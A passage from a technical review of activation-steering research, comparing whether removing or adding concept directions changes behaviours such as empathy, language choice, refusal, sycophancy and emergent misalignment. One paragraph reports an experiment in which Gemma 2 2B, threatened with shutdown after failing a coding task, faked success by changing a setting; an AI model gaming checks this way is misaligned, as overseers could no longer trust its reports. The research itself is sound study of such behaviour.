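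Length probably matters, even though every layer normalises its input, because each layer adds its output to the stream without normalising the stream itself. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 50, it turns a stream of length 100 by 27 degrees but a stream of length 120 by only 23. Stretching the stream therefore weakens the influence of later layers, whose outputs may be abnormal because their input is unusual. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information, but this is harder to reconcile with normalisation, because stretching a vector doesn't change the proportions between the concept and everything else.

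## Do removal and addition tests agree?

Removing a direction may or may not change a behaviour, and the same is true of adding it, so there are four possible outcomes. To show that a behaviour can depend on a direction that doesn't control it, we need clear cases where removing the direction changes the behaviour but adding it doesn't. Such cases are hard to establish because a test can miss a real effect for many reasons. The dose or the layer may be wrong, the measure may not detect small changes, or the behaviour may already be near its floor or ceiling.

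### Where both tests work

Clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B are still the best example of removal and addition tests agreeing. Jalal-Kamali added the direction at relative doses from about −1 to 1, and the share of replies that asked a clarifying question rose from 0 to 86 percent. Removing the direction cut these questions by more than 50 percent in both halves of the data, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.

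Nearly all the replies that changed did so in the same direction. In the first half, removal stopped the model from asking a question in 14 cases and made it ask one in 2. In the second half, the counts were 18 and 0. Jalal-Kamali learned a separate direction for each half, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result does not depend on one particular set of examples.

Removing the direction had a weaker effect than subtracting a large multiple of it. In the first half, removal left clarifying questions in 18 percent of replies, about as many as a coefficient of −3, while a coefficient of −12 eliminated them. Removal takes out only the component already in the stream, but subtraction can push that component far below zero. A direction can therefore suppress a behaviour when subtracted but seem to fail when removed, because removal is the smaller change.

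The setting also suited both tests. Without steering, Llama asked clarifying questions about 40 percent of the time, so the rate could rise or fall. All the requests were slightly off, so anything else that a clarifying question requires was probably present. This is like starting with x₂ already high in the two-ingredient toy model. The experiment does not show that adding the direction would make Llama ask questions about a perfectly clear request.

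The two tests also agree for the language a model writes in, but only if the experimenter removes the direction at the right layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, adding the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 of a small Qwen model produced text in which 99.4 percent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for a random direction of the same length. Removing the direction at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 percent. Removing it at early or middle layers left the share close to 89 percent, so an experimenter who had tried only those layers would have concluded that removal has no effect. The paper interprets the layer 24 result as the model falling back on English, and does not claim that the direction is strictly necessary.

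The two tests can also agree on average without agreeing on individual examples. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, ran both tests on the same examples by replacing and restoring parts of the activations. In one setting, the interventions recovered about 85 percent of the answers, but the selected components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15 percent of examples. This comparison is rarely possible in steering experiments, because the two tests usually need different prompts.

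### Two empathy directions

The best-documented case where removal works and addition seems to fail concerns empathy. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and separated empathy into a cognitive part, called Recognition, and an affective part, called Resonance. Recognition is showing that one understands what the other person is going through, and Resonance is responding with warmth or concern.

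Each direction was the difference between the means of 100 highly rated and 100 poorly rated replies from a dataset of online support conversations. Such a direction may reflect the wording of the replies, so Jisun chose the layer where the direction best separated the two groups after a correction for surface features of the text.

For the addition test, Jisun added the direction at one layer and every token, with doses from −8 to +8 standard deviations of its natural projection. The model answered 50 prompts, of which 40 were from people with emotional troubles and 10 were neutral. For the removal test, Jisun removed the direction at every layer and token, and used five random directions as controls. Two judge models rated the replies from 1 to 7, and a classifier trained on human ratings scored them from 0 to 2.

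In Gemma, removing the Recognition direction lowered the classifier's average cognitive score from 0.31 to 0.11. GPT-4o, one of the judges, rated the replies 0.40 points lower than it did after the random removals. But the replies also became shorter, averaging 66 words instead of 100, and GPT-4o tends to rate longer replies higher. After Jisun adjusted for length and prompt, the drop in GPT-4o's rating was 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. The classifier reads at most 64 tokens, so length should affect its score less. That score still fell by 0.19 after the same adjustment, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.35.

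The evidence for the removal effect therefore comes mainly from one classifier in one model. Llama and Qwen showed no such effect, but Jisun tested removal in those models on only 15 prompts, which is enough to detect only changes of about one point or more on the judges' scale.

Adding the Recognition direction gave a flat curve in all three models. Jisun calls the result unmeasurable rather than null, because the classifier might have missed a real improvement. To check its sensitivity, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply named what the person was going through and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 pairs, but the average difference of 0.12 was not statistically significant. On 617 human-rated replies, the classifier never predicted the middle of its three levels, so it works almost like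 a yes-or-no test.

Jisun still trusts the same classifier for the removal result because that change was much coarser. In Gemma, the average cognitive score was 0.21 higher for replies to emotional prompts than for replies to neutral ones, and removal lowered the score by almost the same amount. This defence is reasonable, but it also implies that the classifier would probably have detected a rise from addition as large as the drop from removal. The flat curve is therefore some evidence against strong control, though addition could still have a modest effect.

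The two tests also acted on different layers. Removal covered every layer, but the main addition test in Gemma used layer 40, the second-to-last of 42, where little computation remains for an added vector to influence. (Jisun also steered at a second layer, chosen without the correction for surface features.) At layer 40, a dose of 8 reduced the text to repetition, so the highest usable dose was 4. At that dose, the classifier's cognitive score was meant to rise but fell by 0.15, although the fall was not significant after Jisun corrected for the number of tests.

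The Resonance direction allows a better test of addition, because the classifier and both judges could reliably distinguish warm replies from neutral ones. Jisun compared the rise in the affective score at a dose of 8 with the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts:

| Model | Rise in affective score | Natural gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
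| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

In Qwen, the score rose steadily with the dose, and it rose more than with any of 12 random directions of the same length. GPT-4o's ratings also rose, but the second judge's did not. The rise in Llama disappeared when Jisun steered at the layer chosen with the correction for surface features.

Jisun raised Gemma's dose to 24, three times the original maximum, and the text changed substantially without breaking down. The gain was still only 0.04 at a dose of 16 and 0.01 at 24, so too small a dose does not explain Gemma's result. A ceiling is more likely, because Gemma's replies to emotional prompts already had high affective scores.

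It is unclear whether people would notice even the change in Qwen. Six volunteers compared steered and unsteered replies, choosing the steered one 13 times, the unsteered one 16 times and neither 19 times. But the same volunteers did no better than chance on practice pairs in which Jisun had made one reply warmer, so their choices are weak evidence about the steering.

The removal tests for Resonance were also inconclusive. In Qwen, 15 prompts were too few to detect an effect as small as the one from addition. In Gemma, removing the direction had a statistically clear effect as measured by the classifier, but the effect measured by the judge did not meet Jisun's standard. Resonance in Gemma is therefore a second, weaker candidate for dependence without control.

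### Where only addition works

Removing a direction cannot reduce a behaviour that is already absent. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), adding a direction made models express distress, but removing it changed almost nothing in 24 of 25 models. According to the paper, the unsteered models mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no feelings, so there was no distress to remove. A fairer test would start from prompts that make a model express distress without steering.

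Addition tests have the opposite problem when a behaviour is already near its ceiling. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compared 19 traits in one model and found that steering could greatly increase anger and exaggeration but had little room to increase traits the model already showed, such as talkativeness.

The way researchers score necessity can also make the two tests disagree. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of three kinds of sycophancy, gave sets of eight directions sufficiency scores of 0.40 to 0.98 and necessity scores below 0.07. The necessity score is the change in the model's predictions when the directions are removed, divided by the change when the whole layer is set to zero, with both changes measured relative to random directions. Setting a layer to zero disrupts everything that layer does, including grammar and factual recall, so removing eight directions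 could eliminate most of the sycophancy and still score close to zero.

A small independent experiment from April 2026 tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in several open models. Subtracting larger multiples of each direction steadily reduced the behaviour in every case, but removing the direction sometimes did not. Removing the difference-of-means direction reduced both behaviours in Llama 3 but slightly increased refusal in Gemma 2. Removing directions found by logistic regression instead reduced refusal in Gemma 2 but not sycophancy in Llama 3.

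Since the outcome depended on how the experimenter learned the direction, the failures probably come from imperfect directions rather than from behaviours that don't depend on any direction. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first of two numbers in the stream, and the second represents something unrelated, such as formality. The ideal direction is (1, 0). If the examples of the behaviour were also more formal, the learned direction might be u = (0.6, 0.8).

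Adding 5u raises the first number by 3, so steering works, though less efficiently than it could. Removal works much less well. A stream of (5, 0) has a component of 3 along u, and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4), which keeps 64 percent of the first number, the quantity that matters. A stream of (5, −5) has a component of −1, and removing it gives (5.6, −4.2). This raises the first number, so removal would strengthen the behaviour, as it did for refusal in Gemma. In the same experiment, correcting the Gemma direction for the largest source of unrelated variation turned the 3-point rise after removal into a 17-point fall.

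Jiang's work suggests another explanation, that the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere. Or adding the direction may produce the behaviour artificially. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a direction may bypass the computation that normally produces it. In that case both results are correct, because the direction can be used to control the behaviour even though the model doesn't rely on it.

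Another small independent experiment, on cheating in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, does not really compare the two tests, though its results seem to show the same pattern. The model had failed a coding task seven times, faced a threat of shutdown, and could fake a success by changing a setting. It cheated in 26 percent of runs without steering, 44 percent when steered towards calm and confidence, and 4 percent when steered the other way. The experimenter then trained classifiers to predict cheating from the activations and subtracted their directions at every token. In five of six comparisons, the rate of cheating changed by no more than about 10 percentage points.

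So the directions that worked when added were not the ones that failed when subtracted. With 30 to 50 replies per condition, the experiment could have missed an effect of about 20 points in any one comparison.

### When the tests use different models

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested both removal and addition on emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning). They fine-tuned separate versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code or bad medical advice. For each kind of training data, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones.

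In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction in the most effective group of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22 percent. Removing the model's own direction at every layer reduced the rate to 3.1 percent but made the answers less coherent.

In the main addition test, Drake and Eberstadt added the insecure-code direction to models that shared the original pretraining but had not been fine-tuned on insecure code. On average, 2.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. The effect is small, but it also appeared on 20 questions that had not been used to learn the direction, where 6.3 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4 percent for a random direction and 3.8 percent without steering.

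In these results, one direction works when removed and another works when added. Their cosine similarity is only 0.27 after correcting for the uneven spread of activations. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model did not reduce its misalignment.

The medical direction by itself looks more like a case of dependence without control. Adding it to the base model had a modest effect that clearly differed from the controls only at the highest dose. But the removal test used the fine-tuned medical model, and fine-tuning may have added other things the behaviour needs. Adding more of the direction to the medical model would be a fairer comparison.

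Drake and Eberstadt also built a persona vector from the original chat model without any data on emergent misalignment. Adding this vector produced misaligned answers in all three models they tested it on. Removing it from the medical model did not help. After removal, 27.3 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 10.1 percent after removing the model's own direction in the same run. But removal was most effective in a group of layers at the very end of the network, and removing the vector at every layer made the model's answers incoherent, so Drake and Eberstadt make no claim about whether the vector is necessary.

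Whether adding a vector works can depend on the model that receives it. In the original chat model, the independently built vector raised the share of misaligned answers to 11.5 percent. The insecure-code direction, added at the same length, produced no misaligned answers out of 800. At 1.5 times that length, only 38 percent of answers were coherent and about 1 percent were misaligned. The same direction had worked in the base model and in a version of the chat model fine-tuned on secure code.

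The timing of suppression also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained two models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the medical direction. After training, the models gave misaligned answers more often than without steering: 50 percent of the time instead of 24 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 28 percent instead of 19 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering away from random directions did not raise the rate. They think training compensated by pushing the model further along the medical direction. Like the mice that recovered while their visual cortex was silenced, a model that can still learn may respond to suppression very differently from one whose weights are fixed.

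### When removal does general damage, or nothing works

Even a large removal effect may have little to do with the behaviour. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damaged language models to produce impaired speech and learned a direction for each of 54 kinds of damage. Adding the direction restored normal answers in fewer than one in ten attempts, though this was almost twice the rate for random directions. Removing it stopped the impairments, but this doesn't show that they depended on it, because removal also changed the undamaged model's answers in all 54 cases, and removing random directions stopped most of the impairments too. A test of necessity therefore has to check that removal leaves unrelated abilities intact. Removing the Recognition direction shortened Gemma's replies by a third, so this concern applies to Jisun's result as well.

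Some directions have little effect in either test, even though a classifier can use them to detect the concept. Jisun learned another empathy direction from replies the model generated instead of from text it was given. Neither adding nor removing this direction changed the judged scores by much in any of the three models, though the removal tests used only 15 prompts.

*Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of models that control robots, examined a direction that encodes how far the robot has been rotated off course. The researchers exchanged activations between each run and a mirrored version of it to see which parts determined how the robot turned. In three comparisons, exchanging only the rotation direction accounted for at most 0.2 percent of the mirrored run's effect on the turn. Exchanging everything else at the same token accounted for 24, 3 and 1 percent. The model evidently encodes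 the rotation but makes little use of that direction at that token. But in two of the three comparisons the whole token had little influence, so rotation information elsewhere may affect the turn.

### How strong is the case for dependence without control?

A convincing example of disagreement would apply both tests to the same direction in the same model. Removing the direction would weaken the behaviour more than random removals do and leave unrelated abilities alone. Adding it would fail to strengthen the behaviour at several suitable layers and at doses up to the point where the text breaks down. The range of doses matters because, as Liu notes, a single conventional dose can make the same neuron look controllable or merely destructive. The behaviour would also need room to increase, and the measure would need to be sensitive enough to detect it.

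Three of the cases already described come closest to answering this question. Another comes from Aamir and Bin Adil (2026). In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, they looked for a direction behind capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for this drop was 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points. They did not test adding the direction.

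| Direction | Effect of removal | Effect of addition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Gemma 2 9B | Cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11 | None detected | Coarse measure; main test near the last layer |
| Resonance, Gemma 2 9B | Clear on the classifier, not on the judge | Rise of 0.05 or less | Weak removal result; scores already high |
| Bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% | Modest, mainly at the highest dose | Tests used different models |
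| Capitulation, Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong switches fell from 17.8% to 13.0% | Not tested | No addition test |

The toy model proves that dependence without control is possible, but none of these experiments has yet shown it for a concept direction in a language model. The experiments do show that a successful removal test is poor evidence that addition will work. Removing the Recognition direction had an effect, but Jisun could not find a dose that raised the cognitive score.

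The reverse pattern, where addition works and removal fails, is easier to find but just as hard to interpret. In some of these cases, the model wasn't showing the behaviour, so there was nothing to remove. In others, the direction may have been imperfect, or the removal may have missed another copy of the information. These failures matter more for understanding how the model normally produces the behaviour than for controlling it, because a successful addition test over a range of doses is direct evidence of control.

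Adding the capitulation direction is the easiest next test. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest it and say that a failure to increase capitulation would be informative. Qwen switched to a wrong answer less than a fifth of the time, which leaves plenty of room for an increase, and each answer can be graded as right or wrong. The removal result also needs a stronger control. For comparison, they removed a direction that had failed their quality check, but from a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing random directions from the 7B model would show whether the fall of 4.8 points was specific to the capitulation direction.

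## Can a working control direction be identified in advance?

Testing a direction properly takes many runs, because the experimenter has to vary the dose, the layer and the prompts. A quick measurement that identified good directions beforehand would save most of that work. A successful removal test is a poor predictor of control, as discussed in the previous section. Researchers have also tried to predict control from classifier accuracy, the consistency of the training examples, the direction's alignment with the model's output, and gradients.

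### Probe accuracy

The obvious guess is that a concept that a classifier, or probe, reads well will also steer well. Yap's five trait vectors all came from classifiers. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the classifier explained on new prompts. The effect is the standardised change in tool calls other than questions to the user, in the condition that Yap highlights for each trait:

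| Trait | R² | Effect on other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | 1.04 |
| Risk calibration | 0.795 | 0.00 |
| Tool use | 0.792 | 0.39 |
| Deference | 0.737 | 0.80 |
| Persistence | 0.561 | 0.28 |

Risk calibration and tool use give the cleanest comparison because their vectors came from the same layer and sparse autoencoder, had similar lengths (22.5 and 23.8) and were nearly perpendicular. At a coefficient of 2, the risk-calibration vector raised Yap's own measure of risk-taking, the share of tool calls that run code or write files, by 0.40 standard deviations, and the tool-use vector raised it by 0.45. Yap's conclusion that the risk-calibration direction is "causally inert" therefore goes too far. R² did not rank the traits by the size of their effects, since deference had a lower R² than either of these two but a larger effect.

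The labels may be part of the problem. They recorded which prompts Yap had written to encourage a trait, so a classifier could score well by recognising their wording.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu (2026) tried to use a readable signal to correct mistakes. (This is a different Liu from Hongliang Liu, who proposed the control-window law.) Llama 3.1 8B answered each medical exam question ten times. Ming Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was long and the model got the same question right in at least 60 percent of its attempts. A classifier distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy. Distinguishing overthinking from other wrong answers was much harder, with a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent.

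None of the 29 configurations for steering away from overthinking, each tested on up to 1,273 questions, reliably improved accuracy. The main targeted method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.8 to 2.4), and adding the direction shared by all kinds of wrong answer lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the three conditions that Ming Liu examined in detail, so the doses were large enough to have an effect. Steering worked no better on questions where the classifier was more confident (correlation −0.002).

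Correcting answers is a harder test of steering than changing a trait, because a single fixed vector has to correct different errors. One question may need a different diagnosis and another a different drug. The result is good evidence that steering can't always correct an error that can be detected in a model's activations, but it is weaker evidence about steering traits such as flattery or formality.

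*Representation Without Control* tested a simpler behaviour, the size of a bet. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. The researchers built a direction for settled versus open outcomes from 756 pairs of prompts, at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. It ranked 91.1 percent of new pairs correctly, and 80.6 percent of pairs in the prompts that asked for a bet. They added the direction at the last token of 648 betting prompts, with doses from −50 to 150. The median change in the bet was zero at every dose. The mean bet, on a scale of 1 to 1,000 francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs at the positive doses and by 12 at the negative dose.

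The paper argues that even if the dose had been too small, changing its sign would still have reversed the effect. But noise larger than the effect could hide that reversal. The largest dose was about equal to the natural gap of 137 between settled and open outcomes in the betting prompts, and Gemma 3 models may need much more. In Pinto's tests of a larger Gemma 3 model, the midpoint dose for refusal was more than ten times as high as this experiment's largest dose. The experiment therefore rules out control with modest doses at one layer and one token, but gives little evidence about higher doses.

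### Why the best classifier can be a poor steering vector

The best direction for classifying a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose the average activations with and without a concept differ by 1 in each of two numbers. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. A good classifier relies more on the second number because it is less noisy. The standard formula, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance within the groups, gives weights of 1 and 100. A push of length 1 along that direction changes the first number by only 0.01, so it has almost no effect if the behaviour depends on that number. A push of the same length along the difference of means changes both numbers by 0.71.

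Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), scaled to length one

A small λ gives a direction close to the classifier's, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. All the directions were compared at the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more. The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in models from three families. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classification was. An intermediate direction sometimes steered sentiment 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared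 when the texts used for classifying and steering matched.

Classifier directions sometimes steer a model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a direction trained to predict correctness had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 new questions in Qwen2-7B, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. The total effect is the difference between the two ends of the dose range, so part of it may come from making answers worse. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the average of four classifier directions steered better than a difference of means. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, including both of these, and none consistently improved success on new questions. Its tests were small, and one had only 12 tasks.

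Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers in speech-recognition models. For speaker sex in one model, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004, and the best layers for probing and steering were far apart, at 9 and 23. For speaker age in another model, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers were adjacent.

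### Agreement among the training examples

A difference of means averages the differences between many pairs of examples, and those differences may point in different directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how well they align, using the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. If each difference consists of a shared part of length 5 and a perpendicular scatter of length 5, the cosine is 0.71, and it drops to 0.10 if the scatter has length 50.

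Braun also measured separation along the steering vector:

d′ = (difference between the two groups' means) / (their typical standard deviation)

Braun tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Higher agreement and higher separation were each associated with a larger average effect and with fewer questions on which steering made the intended answer less likely. Steering had this opposite effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across sets.

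The line used to measure separation matters. For sets that steered badly, the groups overlapped heavily along the steering vector, yet a classifier trained on the same activations could separate them almost perfectly. This helps explain why probe accuracy has been a poor predictor of steering. With thousands of numbers per activation, a classifier can nearly always find some line that separates two groups, whether or not the steering vector points along it.

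Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the first group + total variance of the second)

They measured steerability as the slope of the difference in logits between the two answers as the coefficient rises. The correlation between SNR and this slope was 0.76 across all models, datasets and layers, and 0.74 when they controlled for either dataset or layer. The rank correlation fell to 0.56 when they controlled for dataset. Agreement among the pairs predicted the slope nearly as well as SNR did.

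Some of this success may come from the unit of dose. The length of a difference-of-means vector equals the average of each pair's length times its cosine with the vector:

‖v‖ = average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

If every pair's difference has length 50, an agreement of 0.1 gives a vector of length 5 and an agreement of 0.7 gives one of length 35. At a coefficient of 1, the second vector delivers seven times the dose. SNR depends on length even more directly, since its numerator is ‖v‖². Unless the experimenter scales all the vectors to the same length, datasets with good scores also receive larger doses. Braun's more steerable datasets did have longer differences. But dose alone doesn't easily explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, because lengthening a vector should mostly enlarge its effects, not reverse them.

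Another explanation, from Bhattarai and Alhanai, is that the scores detect a badly estimated direction. They generated artificial activations with a known true direction, and SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched it. The experiment involved no model and no behaviour to steer, so it shows only that SNR can be used to distinguish a clean estimate from a noisy one.

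Raising agreement does not necessarily improve steering either. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Adding an instruction or worked examples made the pairs agree much more, and for most datasets ten pairs were then enough to get very close to the final vector. But no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Agreement therefore seems more useful for comparing behaviours whose vectors were built from the same kind of prompt than for choosing which kind to use. All these results come from multiple-choice answers, and such results do not always carry over to free text.

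### Linear accessibility

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the model's own output step in place of a trained classifier. The measure, called linear accessibility, takes a set of prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and works as follows:

1. Run a prompt and take the residual stream at the last token after a chosen layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it, as if all the later layers did not exist. This technique is known as the logit lens.
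3. Check whether the correct answer is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
4. Repeat for all the prompts. The share of correct answers is the accessibility at that layer.

The reasoning is that if the later layers change little, the logits after steering are roughly the original logits plus those of the added vector alone. Steering then works if the vector points towards the right word. Where accessibility is high, the concept is already in the form that the model's output step uses.

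Billa built 24 word-pair concepts, such as Europe and Asia, with matched prompts. The steering vector for each was the average activation when one word was the answer minus the average when the other word was. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's peak accessibility and the largest rise in the target word's probability was 0.86 to 0.91. Accessibility also helped in choosing a layer. For four of five broader kinds of question in Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility gave at least 99 percent of the best possible effect. A trained classifier was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, so its accuracy did not show which layers were good for steering. For questions about sequences, such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the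 best layer for steering.

Much of the headline correlation comes from concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures is based on 9 to 14 concepts. Depth also contributes to the correlation, because accessibility and the steering effect both tend to rise towards the end of the network. Within the five broader kinds of question, controlling for the layer reduced the correlation from 0.78 to 0.51.

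A further difficulty is the dose. Billa added each vector at its natural length, and for eight of the word pairs in Gemma 2 2B the paper reports what that length was:

| Word pair | Peak accessibility | Rise in probability | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 | 112.5 |
| Metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 | 132.8 |
| Solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 | 117.2 |
| Mammal / bird | 0.42 | 0.132 | 57.8 |
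| Day / night | 0.13 | 0.064 | 97.1 |
| Singular / plural | 0.14 | 0.050 | 38.4 |
| Even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 | 13.9 |
| Natural / artificial | 0.00 | 0.000 | 2.4 |

Across these eight pairs, vector length has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the rise in probability, and accessibility has one of 0.67. The longest vector was 55 times as long as the shortest. The relative doses may differ less than that, because the vectors may come from different layers. Even so, some concepts that appeared impossible to steer may have received only a very small push. Repeating the experiment at equal relative doses would show how much of the prediction still holds.

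Even and odd are an exception. Their accessibility was moderate, but steering did almost nothing. When Billa passed the vector alone through the output matrix, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". The vector's length may have contributed to the weak effect, but its direction was also wrong for steering.

### Directions that work through later layers

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found more tasks where steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer than tasks where the lens could read it but steering failed. Nadaf had expected to find the second kind. The experiment covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and past tenses, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each steering vector was the average activation after 15 worked examples minus the average without any. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if steering gave the right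 answer more than 10 percent of the time, and as readable if the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens more than 10 percent of the time at some layer.

In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer was not readable. The answer was readable but steering failed in only 3. A more flexible classifier could read the answer in 5 of the first 10, and no method found it in the other 5. Nadaf reported the best accuracy over all the layers and doses tried, so the 10 percent threshold for successful steering is fairly easy to pass. But some vectors that steered the model to the right answer more than 90 percent of the time still produced meaningless lists of tokens when passed through the output matrix.

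The two studies used different kinds of vector. Billa's vectors represent an answer, such as "Asia", so they work best near the output. Nadaf's represent an instruction, such as "give the opposite", which later layers must carry out to produce an answer. They worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32, so someone who chose the layer by accessibility would have chosen one much too late. Similarly, the refusal vector described earlier worked although it promoted "httphttps", which is unrelated to refusal.

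In Nadaf's data, a much simpler measurement, the model's accuracy on a task without steering or examples, correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87. The vectors mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

Gradients have a similar weakness. Gradient attribution estimates how quickly a score for the behaviour would change if the experimenter added a tiny amount of a vector. For a single neuron's vector v, the estimate is the dot product of v with the score's gradient. If the true effect of a dose t is

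at + ½bt²

then the gradient measures only a. Take one neuron with a = 0.2 and b = 0, and another with a = 0 and b = 2. At a dose of 0.1 their effects are 0.02 and 0.01, but at a dose of 1 they are 0.2 and 1. The gradient ranks the second neuron last, even though it is five times as powerful at a useful dose.

Hongliang Liu found this pattern in real neurons. When ranked by gradient, the neuron that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese was in the bottom few percent, and the neuron that makes Llama multiply instead of add was last of 61. According to Liu, most such neurons push the residual stream in a direction that does not directly affect the output, and later layers amplify the push into a change of behaviour. The multiplication neuron is a partial exception, because its vector lines up with the output. Ranking by gradient also favours neurons with long vectors, which use up the coherence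 budget fastest.

In a comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of four known controllers of refusal. A contrastive screen, which ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between two sets of prompts, found all four after a filter removed neurons likely to cause collapse. The comparison probably favoured the screen, because Liu normally finds candidate neurons with the same kind of screen, and the four may be known only because such screens rank them highly. A high rank also doesn't guarantee control, since the top-ranked neuron in a separate search of Llama had no usable range of doses. The evidence against gradient scores is stronger, because they also fail for language and arithmetic, but Liu limits this finding to gradients of the next token. A gradient computed over a longer stretch of text might do better.

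Ranking neurons by their curvature, b, does not reliably identify in advance which ones will give control. The ranking put the multiplication neuron first among the 61, but in a wider scan of 200 neurons, some of those it selected had no effect when Liu steered with them.

### From single words to long replies

Measuring linear accessibility requires one correct next token. Billa suggests three ways to apply it to longer text: measure it at every step and combine the results, use only the first word of the answer, or add up the probability of all the words that fit the concept. No one has tested these systematically. The third is closest to the concept totals in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, and it would suit topics such as weddings better than traits such as flattery, which have no fixed vocabulary.

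Ming Liu applied a version of the measure to overthinking. The logit lens distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 58.6 percent accuracy, far below the classifier's 81.5 percent, and the direction promoted meaningless tokens. These results are consistent with the failure of steering. But several directions that steer well also promote meaningless tokens, so an experimenter who saw such tokens could have discarded a good vector.

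Ming Liu proposes predicting whether a direction will give control from its specificity ratio, the share of the direction that is not common to other kinds of error. The ratio was 0.12 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal, which did respond to steering. This is plausible because pushing along a shared direction disturbs everything that uses it. Consistent with this, removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions changed it by 0.3 points on average. But the comparison covers only two behaviours, so any measure on which they differ would predict the outcome equally well.

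Side effects may be easier to predict than success. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicted them in four models from simple statistics of each feature, but the useful statistics differed from model to model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* aims to predict, before the model finishes its reply, whether a steering attempt will succeed. This would reduce the compute needed for each trial, so an experimenter could test more doses.

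## Does a dose set in one setting hold in another?

Researchers usually choose a dose on one set of prompts, then use it on new prompts and sometimes for a different kind of task or in a different model. Each change can alter the dose's effect. Even with the same model and task, prompts differ in how much steering they need.

### A smooth average from sharp switches

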